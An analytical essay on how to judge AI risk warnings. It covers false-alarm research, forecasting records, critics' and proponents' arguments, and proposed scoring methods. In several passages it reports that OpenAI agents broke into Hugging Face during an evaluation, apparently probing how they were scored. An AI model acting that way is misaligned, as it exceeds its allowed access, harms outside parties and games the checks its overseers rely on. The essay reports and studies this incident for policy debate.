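In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) studied US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that, with other factors held constant, tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of past warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, a typical difference between areas, was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. These findings influenced forecasters. James Spann, a meteorologist in Birmingham, Alabama, where almost 80% of warnings were false, told The Christian Science Monitor (*Tornado watchers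 are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*) that he had no doubt false alarms had killed people in 2011. However, casualty records don't show whether people ignored the warnings, and places with many false alarms may differ from others in ways the study could not measure.

Trainor and colleagues telephoned people within about a month of each of 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010 and asked what they had done. Where the county's false-alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds that a person had sheltered rather than done nothing were about 39% lower. But residents had little idea of the ratio. Nearly two-thirds rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although in most areas more than half of the warnings were false. These ratings did not predict what people did. It is hard to see how a ratio people don't notice could change their behavior so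 much, unless it works through vague memories or stands in for some other difference between counties. Only 11% of the households responded, and the researchers urged "significant caution".

*Cry Wolf Effect* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto 2019), a larger study, found no such effect in four online surveys of about 4,160 people in the southeastern states. The false-alarm ratio in a respondent's county did not predict whether that person had acted on a warning. Respondents guessed that 39% of warnings were false, when the average in their counties was about 87%. After a false alarm they reported relief and gratitude more than anger, and 58% said it would make them more likely to follow the next warning, though 38% said they would second-guess it. These stated intentions are weak evidence of behavior. The county ratios were also noisy because each rested on about a dozen warnings over five years, and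 such noise tends to hide a real effect.

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, varied the false alarm rate in a laboratory experiment where people decided whether to salt a town's roads, using advice from a computer program. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, the experiment had 354 participants, and those whose advice to salt was wrong 68% of the time followed it less often than those whose advice was wrong 64% of the time. The effect was moderate, and slightly lowering the false alarm rate made no significant difference. Giving people the probability of freezing helped more than reducing false alarms.

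Bolton and Katok found something similar in a game where players could pay 75 tokens to avoid a possible loss of 100. When paying was the better choice, players who saw the probability paid 88% of the time, compared with 62% for players who were only advised to pay. False alarms weakened both groups' response to later warnings, but the effect was larger in the advice-only group. A speaker who gives a 20% chance of an event looks less wrong when it doesn't happen than one who says it is coming, because the forecast allowed for that outcome.

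Together, the studies suggest that false alarms reduce the response to later warnings, though the size of the effect is uncertain and probably smaller than Simmons and Sutter's casualty figures imply. The worst cases may involve warnings with no justification at all. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes Carnation, a small town in Washington State where faulty dam sirens sounded eight false alarms in the four years from 2020. The mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and found that nobody else was coming.

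This evidence transfers only loosely to AI. A tornado warning expires within the hour and another soon follows from the same office, whereas AI warnings come from many speakers and may take years to test. Still, the cost–loss rule can allow for lost trust. If a false alarm does $2 billion of harm by weakening the response to later warnings, the threshold for warning in the example with the $5 billion precaution rises from 0.625% to about 0.87%. This justifies somewhat more caution, but a 2% risk would still warrant a warning.

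### What the speaker has to supply

Someone who claims that a warning was justified even though nothing happened needs to give the probability of a specific event within a specific period, the evidence they had at the time, the cost of the action they urged, and an estimate of how much risk that action would have removed. Anderson came close to doing this for Y2K. He published his probabilities 18 months ahead and explained in December 1999 what had changed his mind.

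Amodei's 2023 testimony only partly meets this standard. He described his evidence, but he gave the probability of the capability only in words, gave no probability for an attack, and did not estimate what would be lost by slowing AI development.

His requests need very different amounts of evidence. Suppose that an attack would kill 100,000 people, a loss of $1 trillion at $10 million a death, and that either of two measures, whose costs I have invented, would halve the risk. A testing program costing $100 million a year is worthwhile if the yearly risk exceeds 0.02%, and the experts' findings plausibly supported a risk that high. Slowing the whole industry at a cost of $200 billion a year would require a yearly risk of 40%, and nothing he presented supported a risk near that for biological attacks alone. He also had other dangers in mind, and counting them would lower the risk of biological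 attack needed to justify the slowdown.

Anyone who now defends the costlier request has to find probabilities that someone wrote down in 2023, because a defender who picks the probability in 2026 can always pick one that clears the threshold.

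## Why critics and proponents score the same events differently

A warning's critics can choose which claim to score, just as its defenders can choose its probability afterwards. By the fall of 2026, both camps had published verdicts in their own favor. In August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd concluded that almost everyone had expected too little of AI. Sacks and Todd would probably agree about most of the facts.

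### What each side scored

Sacks was judging one prediction, that the leading AI model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and soon become a superintelligence. The economist Tyler Cowen reprinted his post with approval in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct*. Sacks saw the leading models getting similar benchmark scores, companies repeatedly overtaking one another, and models specializing in different things. His description was fair and has held up reasonably well. Even Claude Mythos Preview was only about four months of ordinary progress ahead of a public rival at exploiting software flaws.

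Sacks' description is weaker evidence against the prediction itself. People who expect a runaway lead mostly expect it to begin once AI can do AI research alone, and Kokotajlo gives that only a 50% chance by the end of 2028. Someone with that view would also have expected the leading companies to be close together in August 2025. The post counts against anyone who thought the lead would begin earlier, but Sacks named no such person. He also wrote that "this could change". Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* added the example of Google, which took over a search market that had seemed settled.

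One of his supporting claims, that AI models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives, now looks wrong. In July 2026, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their evaluation was scored, and it is hard to believe that anyone had told them to.

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored forecasts of what AI would be able to do and how much people would use it, including some of his own.

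| What people forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
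| Share of work tasks done with AI's help (most forecasters) | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics (AI researchers) | about 2054 | September 2026 |

According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. "Almost everyone" is a little strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, close to the actual result of 40.7%. The median was also fairly close on three other tests. The one big miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the models beat the forecast by 20 percentage points. That miss matters most here because hacking is one of the dangers people warned about.

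Critics such as Ioan Marc Jones count only harm. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (2026), written for the British campaign Pull The Plug, Jones listed warnings of mass unemployment, unimaginable risks and loss of control, and concluded that "None of that has come to pass." He could accept every figure in Todd's table and still reach that conclusion. Todd agrees that AI has had no large effect on employment or economic output so far, and says that he and most other forecasters expected this.

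Jones also counts broken promises against the warnings, including Bill Gates's 2004 prediction that spam would be gone within two years and Elon Musk's prediction that someone would soon walk on Mars. These offer some evidence of how well technology bosses forecast, but Todd's comparison is better evidence because it covers AI in the past 18 months. It suggests that what company heads expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

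Jones also scored some warnings before they were due. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, had warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Jones dismissed this a month later. Jones's better complaint is that Coxon gave little detail about how it would happen. Jones also concedes that AI poses serious risks through bioweapons and attacks on infrastructure, which is close to what Amodei told the Senate.

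### From ability to harm

People who agree on what a model can do may still expect very different consequences. The most developed case for the less alarmed view is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and adopting those products, and argue that each stage has its own speed limit. Electric dynamos were common for nearly 40 years before they raised productivity much, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganize their workers. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so seldom that it accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

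Critics also expect defenses to adapt. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't determine whether it is for marketing or fraud, so training models to refuse will always be unreliable. The better defenses are those that already stop human fraudsters, such as email filters and browser warnings. For biological weapons, critics would focus on screening what people buy. Defenders can also use AI to find their own weaknesses before attackers do.

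On this account, a powerful model can arrive without causing major harm that year, and neither the warnings nor the companies' filters explain much of the lack of harm. The argument fits the economic record well but applies less well to catastrophe. Regulators and habits slow a hospital's adoption of AI, which protects people from a bad system, but a criminal can use a model without getting permission or redesigning a factory. By Todd's figures, adoption has also outpaced forecasts, though it still covers only 5.7% of work tasks.

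The break-in at Hugging Face also fits poorly with the essay, in which Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the benefits and risks of AI come mainly from deploying it, not from developing it. OpenAI's agents attacked an outside company during an evaluation, before any customer was involved. The exception is modest because the damage was small, but the attack had nothing to do with how fast businesses adopt AI.

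The clearest evidence that people disagree about what happens after a capability arrives comes from a structured debate. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the epidemic surveys, brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not to read, forecast and debate for eight weeks. According to *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the median worried participant ended with a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilization. The median skeptic gave 0.12%.

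Yet the two groups gave almost the same chance, 88% and 90%, that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important thinking tasks by 2100. They disagreed about how long AI would then take to far exceed human ability, how often it would develop goals that threaten people, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The worried group's median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

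The worried group put the chance of some very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 40%, and the skeptics put it at 30%. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether the harm comes this century. Some of the skeptics said a 1% risk was already too high. The groups were small, and the worried participants came through the effective altruism community, including Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, so they don't represent everyone who warns about AI.

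### Which past to compare with

In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, John Mueller (2026) compares the AI warnings with earlier prophecies of doom. After the First World War, a British prime minister predicted that the next war would wipe out European civilization. H. G. Wells thought the end of life was near. The political scientist Hans Morgenthau wrote in 1979 that the world was moving "ineluctably" toward nuclear war. Mueller quotes six such statements and observes that the disasters never came.

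Mueller's list of six failed prophecies is strong evidence against people who claim certainty, but much weaker evidence against a warning like Evan Hubinger's. Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at over 10%. If each of the six prophecies had independently had a 10% chance of coming true, there would still have been a 53% chance that all six failed. Bringing that chance below 5% would take 29 prophecies. Mueller also chose prophecies that failed, and nobody could have written about a prophecy of human extinction that came true.

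Even some of the failed predictions are open to dispute. After 1918, people feared that another war would bring gas attacks and destroy European civilization. The Second World War killed tens of millions of Europeans, but their civilization survived and the armies hardly used gas. A scorer will mark the prediction wrong if the test is whether it literally came true, and right if the test is whether people had good reason to fear another war.

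Proponents prefer cases in which people took precautions, such as Y2K and the ozone layer. That list is as selective as Mueller's, since it leaves out precautions against dangers that were never real. But Mueller's own argument gives proponents some support. He thinks the world survived partly because, as a New York Times editorial put it, society can restrain a dangerous innovation "once it decides to". If so, somebody had to persuade society to decide, and those who frightened people about nuclear war may deserve some credit.

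The participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate also started from different historical patterns. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, so anything as abrupt as human extinction is unlikely. The worried group started from the arrival of humans on most continents, which often wiped out the large mammals there. Neither starting point is obviously right, because the world has usually changed slowly but has never contained anything more capable than people.

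Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates during the project attributed the change to new attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public. They saw their lower estimates as a sign that the warnings were starting to work. A critic who saw only the numbers could reasonably conclude that these participants were backing away from their earlier views.

### Motives

Some critics discount the warnings because of who gives them. In June 2026, after Anthropic publicly released a model of the same class as Mythos, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that "the world has not ended" and that Anthropic's valuation had jumped after the original alarm. He called the pattern "Scare, hype, release" and traced it back to GPT-2.

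Two months later the investor Gavin Baker accused Amodei of nearly the opposite. He complained that Amodei's gloomy talk had turned the public against AI and encouraged opposition to data centers, making business harder for the whole industry (Kahn 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). Both accusations could be true, because investors and the neighbors of a data center react differently to the same warning. But if warnings attract money from investors and lose the goodwill of neighbors, it is no longer obvious that they are profitable overall.

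Sacks more specifically accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain regulations only it can afford to follow, and Jones suspects something similar. Amodei replied on X that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the largest companies and spare smaller ones, often by exempting firms below a certain revenue or training budget. Anyone can check this by reading the proposals. He denied that warnings from him or other AI leaders were the main cause of the public's dislike of AI, which he called "a crisis of trust". He thought the most accurate criticism was that AI companies had not yet delivered the benefits they promised. His reply is a reasonable defense of speaking about risk, but it doesn't show that his warnings were accurate.

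In September, Marcus (2026) rejected Coxon's claim in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, but defended Coxon against false stories about his career. Coxon had written that the fear inside the companies was "not a marketing stunt", and Hubinger had confirmed it. Marcus accepted that at least some of the companies sincerely believe such things, but he doubted that their technical knowledge helped them much in predicting how a war between people and machines would go. He also argued that a decade of doom talk had mainly made the companies richer and more powerful.

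A speaker's motive matters most when nobody can check the claim. Outsiders could test Mythos, so it makes little difference whether Anthropic also wanted publicity. Nobody can test a 10% chance of extinction in the same way, so a listener has to rely partly on the speaker's judgment. Coxon's resignation is some evidence that he was sincere, but not that he is right.

### The defenses Tetlock found

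The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected political experts' forecasts over about 20 years and published the results in 2005 in *Expert Political Judgment*. According to LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of the book, experts whose forecasts failed protected their reputations with seven kinds of defense. Several of these defenses are common among both critics and proponents in arguments about AI.

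An expert can argue that a forecast was never properly tested because its conditions were not met. Tetlock and his co-authors note in *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) that a prediction that something "might happen", all else equal, is nearly impossible to falsify, since all else never stays equal and "might" can mean anything from 10% to 90%. A proponent can defend Amodei's testimony this way, since companies did add guardrails. Critics use the same argument when they discount the July 2026 attacks because of the test conditions.

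Another defense of a failed prediction is that the event almost happened. OpenAI's description of the Hugging Face break-in as a "warning shot" makes it easier for proponents to use this defense. Critics need it less because they mostly predict that nothing terrible will happen.

People on either side can also say that only the timing was off. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, describes a very fast path to superintelligence, and Todd estimates that events have moved at 70% to 90% of that speed. At that rate, an event the scenario places at the end of 2027 would happen between the spring of 2028 and early 2029. This is a fairly good use of the timing defense because it gives a new date. Marcus's remark that superintelligent machines are "not true yet, though presumably true eventually" contains no date, so nothing that happens before such machines arrive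 could count against it.

The last common defense is that the forecast was wrong but was the better error to risk. Brundage's defense of the caution over GPT-2 is similar. Critics have a version of it too. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, because they would concentrate power in a few companies. If Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong about superintelligence, they could still say that resisting those measures was the better choice given the risks.

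Any of these defenses may be true, but Tetlock's evidence suggests that people use them too readily. He divided experts into "hedgehogs", who explain the world with one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many and doubt themselves more. After a failed forecast, hedgehogs changed their minds by 19% of the amount that Bayes' rule required, and foxes by 59%. If the evidence should lower an expert's confidence in a theory from 80% to 40%, the typical hedgehog would stop at about 72% and the typical fox at about 56%. When hedgehogs turned out to be right, they moved by 80% of the required amount. They also rejected the near-miss defense when their rivals used it, though they used it themselves. That double standard is a useful sign of bad faith in the AI debate too.

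In Bet On It's *Two Flawless Articles on Overconfidence*, the economist Bryan Caplan reports another of Tetlock's findings, that experts who were at least 80% certain were right only 45% of the time. The experts with the most reason to be surprised kept nearly as much confidence in their theories as everyone else. In Effective Altruism's *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock recalled that neither American liberals nor conservatives had expected Mikhail Gorbachev's Soviet reforms, yet almost everyone felt vindicated afterwards. Even conservatives, who had said the system could not change, took credit for changing it.

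Critics can also protect their position by raising the standard once a capability arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to happen with artificial general intelligence, often defined as a system that can do every economically valuable task. As machines take over some tasks, people move to others, and the goal will "continually move further away". They also discount exam results. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but they think this shows remarkably little about whether it can practice law.

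A harder test is fair if it comes closer to what the warning claimed. Peppin and colleagues had raised the need for hands-on skill months before o3 matched a team of virologists on a written test, so critics who then asked for laboratory evidence were raising an existing objection. It would be unfair for a critic to accept the written test beforehand and then reject it when a model passed.

### Does a good record on AI settle who is right about the risk?

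If people who forecast the near future well also agreed about the risk of catastrophe, everyone else could follow them. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out whether they do with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts made and debated forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics between June and October 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

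The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to AI achievements that later occurred.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
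| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but each result favored the experts by between two and four to one. If the four results were independent, they would together favor the experts by about 65 to 1, but the real figure is much lower because faster progress raises all the scores at once.

Proponents can fairly take this as a reason to trust superforecasters less about the pace of AI. The climate questions are a reason for some caution about experts too. Superforecasters expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, climate experts expected $3.50, and it cost $7.50. Experts may tend to expect fast change in their own field, which would have helped them on AI and hurt them on hydrogen. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.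 The Forecasting Research Institute's September 2025 announcement of the results, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, adds that both did far better than educated members of the public.

The institute then compared each person's accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so accurate forecasters were about as worried as inaccurate ones. Tetlock had found that people who forecast the short term well also do better over longer periods, but we can't use that finding to judge who is right about long-term risk when the best short-term forecasters disagree about it.

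The test was not very sensitive, so it could have missed a real link between accuracy and beliefs about AI risk. Most of the 38 questions were not about AI, and the best and worst groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a formula that assumed nothing would change, because many of the questions concerned slow trends or rare events. The next group of questions will have answers in 2030.

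The institute's 2023 debate supports the same conclusion. Its participants looked for questions with answers by 2030 that would bring the two sides together, and found that questions about economic effects and many kinds of AI progress would barely help. So Todd's evidence and Jones's would both leave most of the disagreement unresolved. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

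The two sides score the same events differently partly because they wanted different evidence. The worried group cared most about progress in preventing misalignment. The skeptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said that real demonstrations of dangerous behavior would shift their views. The July 2026 incidents are closer to such a demonstration than anything the skeptics could have seen in 2023, though an AI breaking into another company's systems is not the same as an AI copying itself or avoiding shutdown.

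Three recent events show how critics and proponents can accept the same facts but count different ones. The last two columns list suggested facts that researchers could observe within a few years.

| Event | What proponents count | What critics count | What should move proponents | What should move critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 matches a top team of virologists, April 2025 | The ability came years before most specialists expected | No known AI-assisted attack has followed, and most novices failed in the laboratory | Novices using 2026 models again do no better than novices with only the internet | Novices using 2026 models finish the laboratory tasks far more often |
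| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, July 2026 | Agents attacked a real company, and OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks | The agents were in a hacking test, and the damage was small | Agents stop attacking outsiders once tests have clear limits | Agents attack outsiders during ordinary work, with no hacking task |
| Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026, and releases a similar model in June | The model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws | Anthropic sold a similar model nine weeks later, and no disaster followed | Equally capable models spread without safeguards, and serious attacks do not increase | Serious attacks increase, and investigators trace the increase to models of this class |

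## Rules for scoring warnings that can be fixed in advance

Critics and proponents would have less to argue about if they agreed on a scoring rule before the outcome was known. The rule has to account for people heeding the warning and thereby changing the conditions it described. Forecasting researchers, climate scientists and designers of AI systems have all worked on versions of this problem. Five of their methods could apply to AI warnings, though none suits every warning.

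### A forecast for each branch

A speaker can give one probability for a world that takes precautions and another for a world that doesn't. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 AI experts to do this in a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again. The study ran for three rounds from September to November 2025 and covered 24 kinds of risk. For each risk they knew about, the experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe by late 2030. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy.

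They answered under two scenarios. In "business as usual", organizations and governments add no new AI-specific safeguards. In "pragmatic mitigations", both make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

| Chance of catastrophe by late 2030 | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
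| Number of the 24 risks above 10% | 18 | 5 |

Only the forecasts for the branch the world follows by 2030 can be scored. If people take precautions and there is no catastrophe from AI-assisted weapons or cyberattacks, the 12% forecast will get a Brier score of 0.014, and the 21% forecast for business as usual will get no score. An expert who wanted to frighten governments into acting could have forecast 60% for business as usual without hurting their record, as long as governments acted.

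People may also disagree about which branch the world followed. Saeri and colleagues kept the descriptions short because a specific figure might have swayed the answers, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. Anthropic and OpenAI had already strengthened their biological safeguards before the survey began, so those count as existing practice. Project Glasswing came afterwards, but the definitions don't say how many such projects amount to "pragmatic mitigations".

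The gap between the two columns can be a misleading measure of the benefit of precautions. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) explains this problem with paired forecasts using the example of face masks in an epidemic. A forecaster who is sure that masks save lives may still expect more deaths if the government requires them, because governments require masks when an epidemic is bad.

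The same could happen with AI. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI is equally likely to be very dangerous or slightly dangerous. If it is very dangerous, safeguards cut the risk of disaster from 10% to 4%, and governments adopt them nine times out of ten. If it is slightly dangerous, safeguards cut the risk from 1% to 0.4%, and governments adopt them one time in ten. The risk is 3.6% in worlds with safeguards and 1.9% in worlds without them, even though safeguards cut it by 60% in both cases. Karger and colleagues would instead ask what would happen if the government imposed the policy immediately and everything else stayed the same.

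Scoring many forecasts together is more informative than scoring one. The experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with mitigations, and gave five of them 11% or 12%. Those figures imply that, on average, at least 1.5 of the risks should produce a catastrophe by late 2030. If the risks were independent, the chance of none doing so would be at most about 20%. The real chance is higher because the categories overlap (an AI-designed virus would belong in two of them). Even so, the absence of any catastrophe by then would count against the panel far more than against any single forecast. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts have no record as forecasters and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried.

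### Re-scoring with what actually happened

A climate projection combines an assumption about future emissions with a physical model of how emissions cause warming. Critics can fairly blame a climate scientist for bad physics, but hardly for failing to predict what governments and industry would do.

In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) scored 17 old projections in two ways. They first compared the predicted warming with temperature records, and 10 of the 17 were consistent. They then compared predicted and observed warming per unit of "forcing", the extra heating caused by greenhouse gases and other influences. This removes most of the error from assuming the wrong emissions, and 14 of the 17 were consistent.

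The correction moved five projections from inconsistent to consistent, but it moved one from 1970 the other way, because that projection had combined too much warming per unit of forcing with too little forcing. The average skill score was 0.69 by both methods.

James Hansen's 1988 projections are the closest parallel to Amodei's warning, since they featured prominently in testimony to Congress. The scenario Hansen thought most plausible overestimated later warming by about 54%, largely because it assumed higher levels of methane and halocarbons (which include CFCs) than actually occurred. The Montreal Protocol is presumably part of the reason, so the forecast was wrong partly because people had heeded a different warning. When the actual radiative forcing replaces the forcing Hansen assumed, the projection is consistent with the temperature record.

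The method works poorly if real conditions are far from the assumed ones. The skill score for Hansen's scenario with drastic emissions cuts, in which forcing was roughly constant after 2000, fell from 0.66 to 0.28 after the correction. This is a concern for AI warnings, because a warning that leads to strong safeguards makes real conditions very different from those assumed in the warning.

The nearest equivalent in AI is a forecast of capability. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra published Bio Anchors, a model of when people could afford enough computing power to train an AI system with human-level abilities. Its estimate centered on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares Cotra's assumptions with later estimates. She was close on spending and the price of computing, but she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and they improved by about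 200%. At 200% a year, algorithms become 243 times as efficient in five years, a gain that would take 21 years at 30%.

*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that the hard part was estimating how much computing human-level AI requires, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. If so, correcting the rate of progress would not fix the forecast. There is also no record to check such an estimate against, whereas climate scientists can check their physics against decades of temperatures.

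The growth rates that Amodei gave the senators have held up fairly well. The Astral Codex Ten essay later estimated that effective training compute grows 10.7-fold a year, which is well inside the range his rates imply, though his rate for algorithms was too low. But he gave no formula connecting computing power to AI's skill in biology, or safeguards to risk, so nobody can recalculate the risk using the safeguards that companies later adopted. A short table of the risk at several levels of protection would have made that possible.

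### Forecasts that nobody reads

A forecast can't change the outcome if nobody sees it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, built a scoring method on this fact. They were worried that a very capable AI system might manipulate people through its answers, even if answering questions was all it could do. Their "counterfactual oracle" works as follows:

1. Someone asks the system a question with a measurable answer, such as a company's profit next quarter.
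2. The system answers. Occasionally, at random, the answer is hidden from everyone.
3. If the answer is hidden, an automatic process waits for the real result and rewards the system for accuracy.
4. If the answer is not hidden, the operators switch the system off with no reward, and only then read it.

The system can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so its best strategy is to predict what will happen if nobody reads it. If F is the quantity being predicted and E is the event that nobody reads the answer, the best answer is E(F | E), the expected value of F given E.

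Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with 26 imaginary companies whose profits depended partly on the forecasts. If a company would have made 6 and the system publicly predicted 6, the company made 7.8, which is 70% of 6 plus 60% of the forecast. A public forecast of 10.5 would have come true for that company. The system's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not.

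The hidden figure is more useful for warnings. In the earlier example, where officials take more precautions as the announced risk rises, the counterfactual oracle would announce 20%, the risk if nobody gives a warning. The real risk would then fall to 10%. Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes the same point, that people want predictions about risks to negate themselves. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an AI system could make predictions as if it did not exist or had no effect on the world.

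A witness before Congress can't use the method directly, because testimony has to be heard and hiding a sincere warning at random could allow a preventable disaster. Other people would also have to withhold the same warning. Armstrong and O'Rourke tell operators never to ask another oracle a question whose answer was hidden, because people would then react to the second oracle's answer instead. In 2023, many other people were giving the same warning as Amodei. A single hidden forecast of a rare disaster would also provide almost no evidence.

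Sealing a random subset of forecasts could work for frequent, recoverable harms. A security company could forecast AI-aided break-ins for 40 industries, publish 30 forecasts chosen at random and seal the other 10. The sealed forecasts would show how accurate the company was, and comparing break-ins between the two groups would show how much the warnings helped. The comparison would understate the benefit if the warned industries' suppliers fixed software that everyone used, as happened with Y2K.

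Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe an oracle whose answers people do read. It can choose only from a short list of safe answers, and it works best on questions whose best answer stays the same once people know it. Forecasts of capability come close to meeting that condition, since a warning seldom stops a model from learning biology, but forecasts of harm do not, since a warning can lead people to prevent the harm.

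### Predicting another group's estimate

No outcome will show how likely an attack would have been without safeguards. Karger, Tetlock and colleagues designed reciprocal scoring for such questions. They divide forecasters with good records into separate teams and pay each person according to how close their estimate comes to the other team's median. If everyone expects the other team to work hard and get near the truth, the best way to match its median is to look for the truth too.

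That argument needs at least one person known to be conscientious. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie estimating pandemic deaths over the next century. The three win a prize if they all give the same number, so they could all say zero without doing any work. If Bob and Charlie know that one of the three always does the research, they have to do it too.

To test reciprocal scoring, the researchers had 1,284 people forecast things like the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases a few weeks ahead. They randomly assigned people to groups that could win money for a good Brier score, for matching a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), or at random (the control group). On the main measure, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 with Brier scoring, −0.52 with reciprocal scoring and −0.34 in the control group. Reciprocal scoring did slightly worse on a broader measure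 that covered the whole range of each person's forecast.

In August 2020 two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters used reciprocal scoring to estimate how 13 policies would affect US deaths from COVID-19. The teams ranked the policies very similarly without communicating (the correlation was 0.83), but both may still have been wrong. Their median forecast for total deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and just under 379,000 people died. They ranked a three-week stay-at-home order as the best single policy. Several later studies found weak evidence for such orders, though they often looked at less strict versions.

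Relying on agreement between teams is a bigger problem with AI, where forecasters' opinions differ by group. Two teams drawn from the worried group in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 debate would probably converge near that group's 20% chance of existential catastrophe, and two teams of skeptics near 0.12%. The organizer's choice of forecasters could therefore determine the answer.

The method also penalizes private knowledge, because a forecaster who has seen an unpublished study scores better by ignoring it if the other team hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues propose large teams, so that somebody on the other side probably knows the same thing, but that won't help with evidence that only one company holds. Amodei's warning rested on a study that he described to the public only in outline.

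Of the five methods, only reciprocal scoring can quantify the benefit of a warning or safeguard when neither the outcome with it nor the outcome without it can be observed more than once. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), which Tetlock co-wrote, proposes using it to judge ways of reducing the risk of human extinction. The method's results are best treated as the considered opinion of skilled people.

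### Separate questions for capability and impact

Epoch AI's review of forecasts for 2025 shows that the same people can answer some kinds of question better than others. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, had surveyed 421 people, many of them fairly new to the field and worried about AI.

| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on RE-Bench, a test of machine learning research (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
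| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Score on OSWorld, a test of using a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| OpenAI raises its rating of biological, chemical and nuclear risk to high | 30% likely | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its rating of cybersecurity risk to medium | 60% likely | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its rating of model autonomy to medium | 65% likely | Yes |
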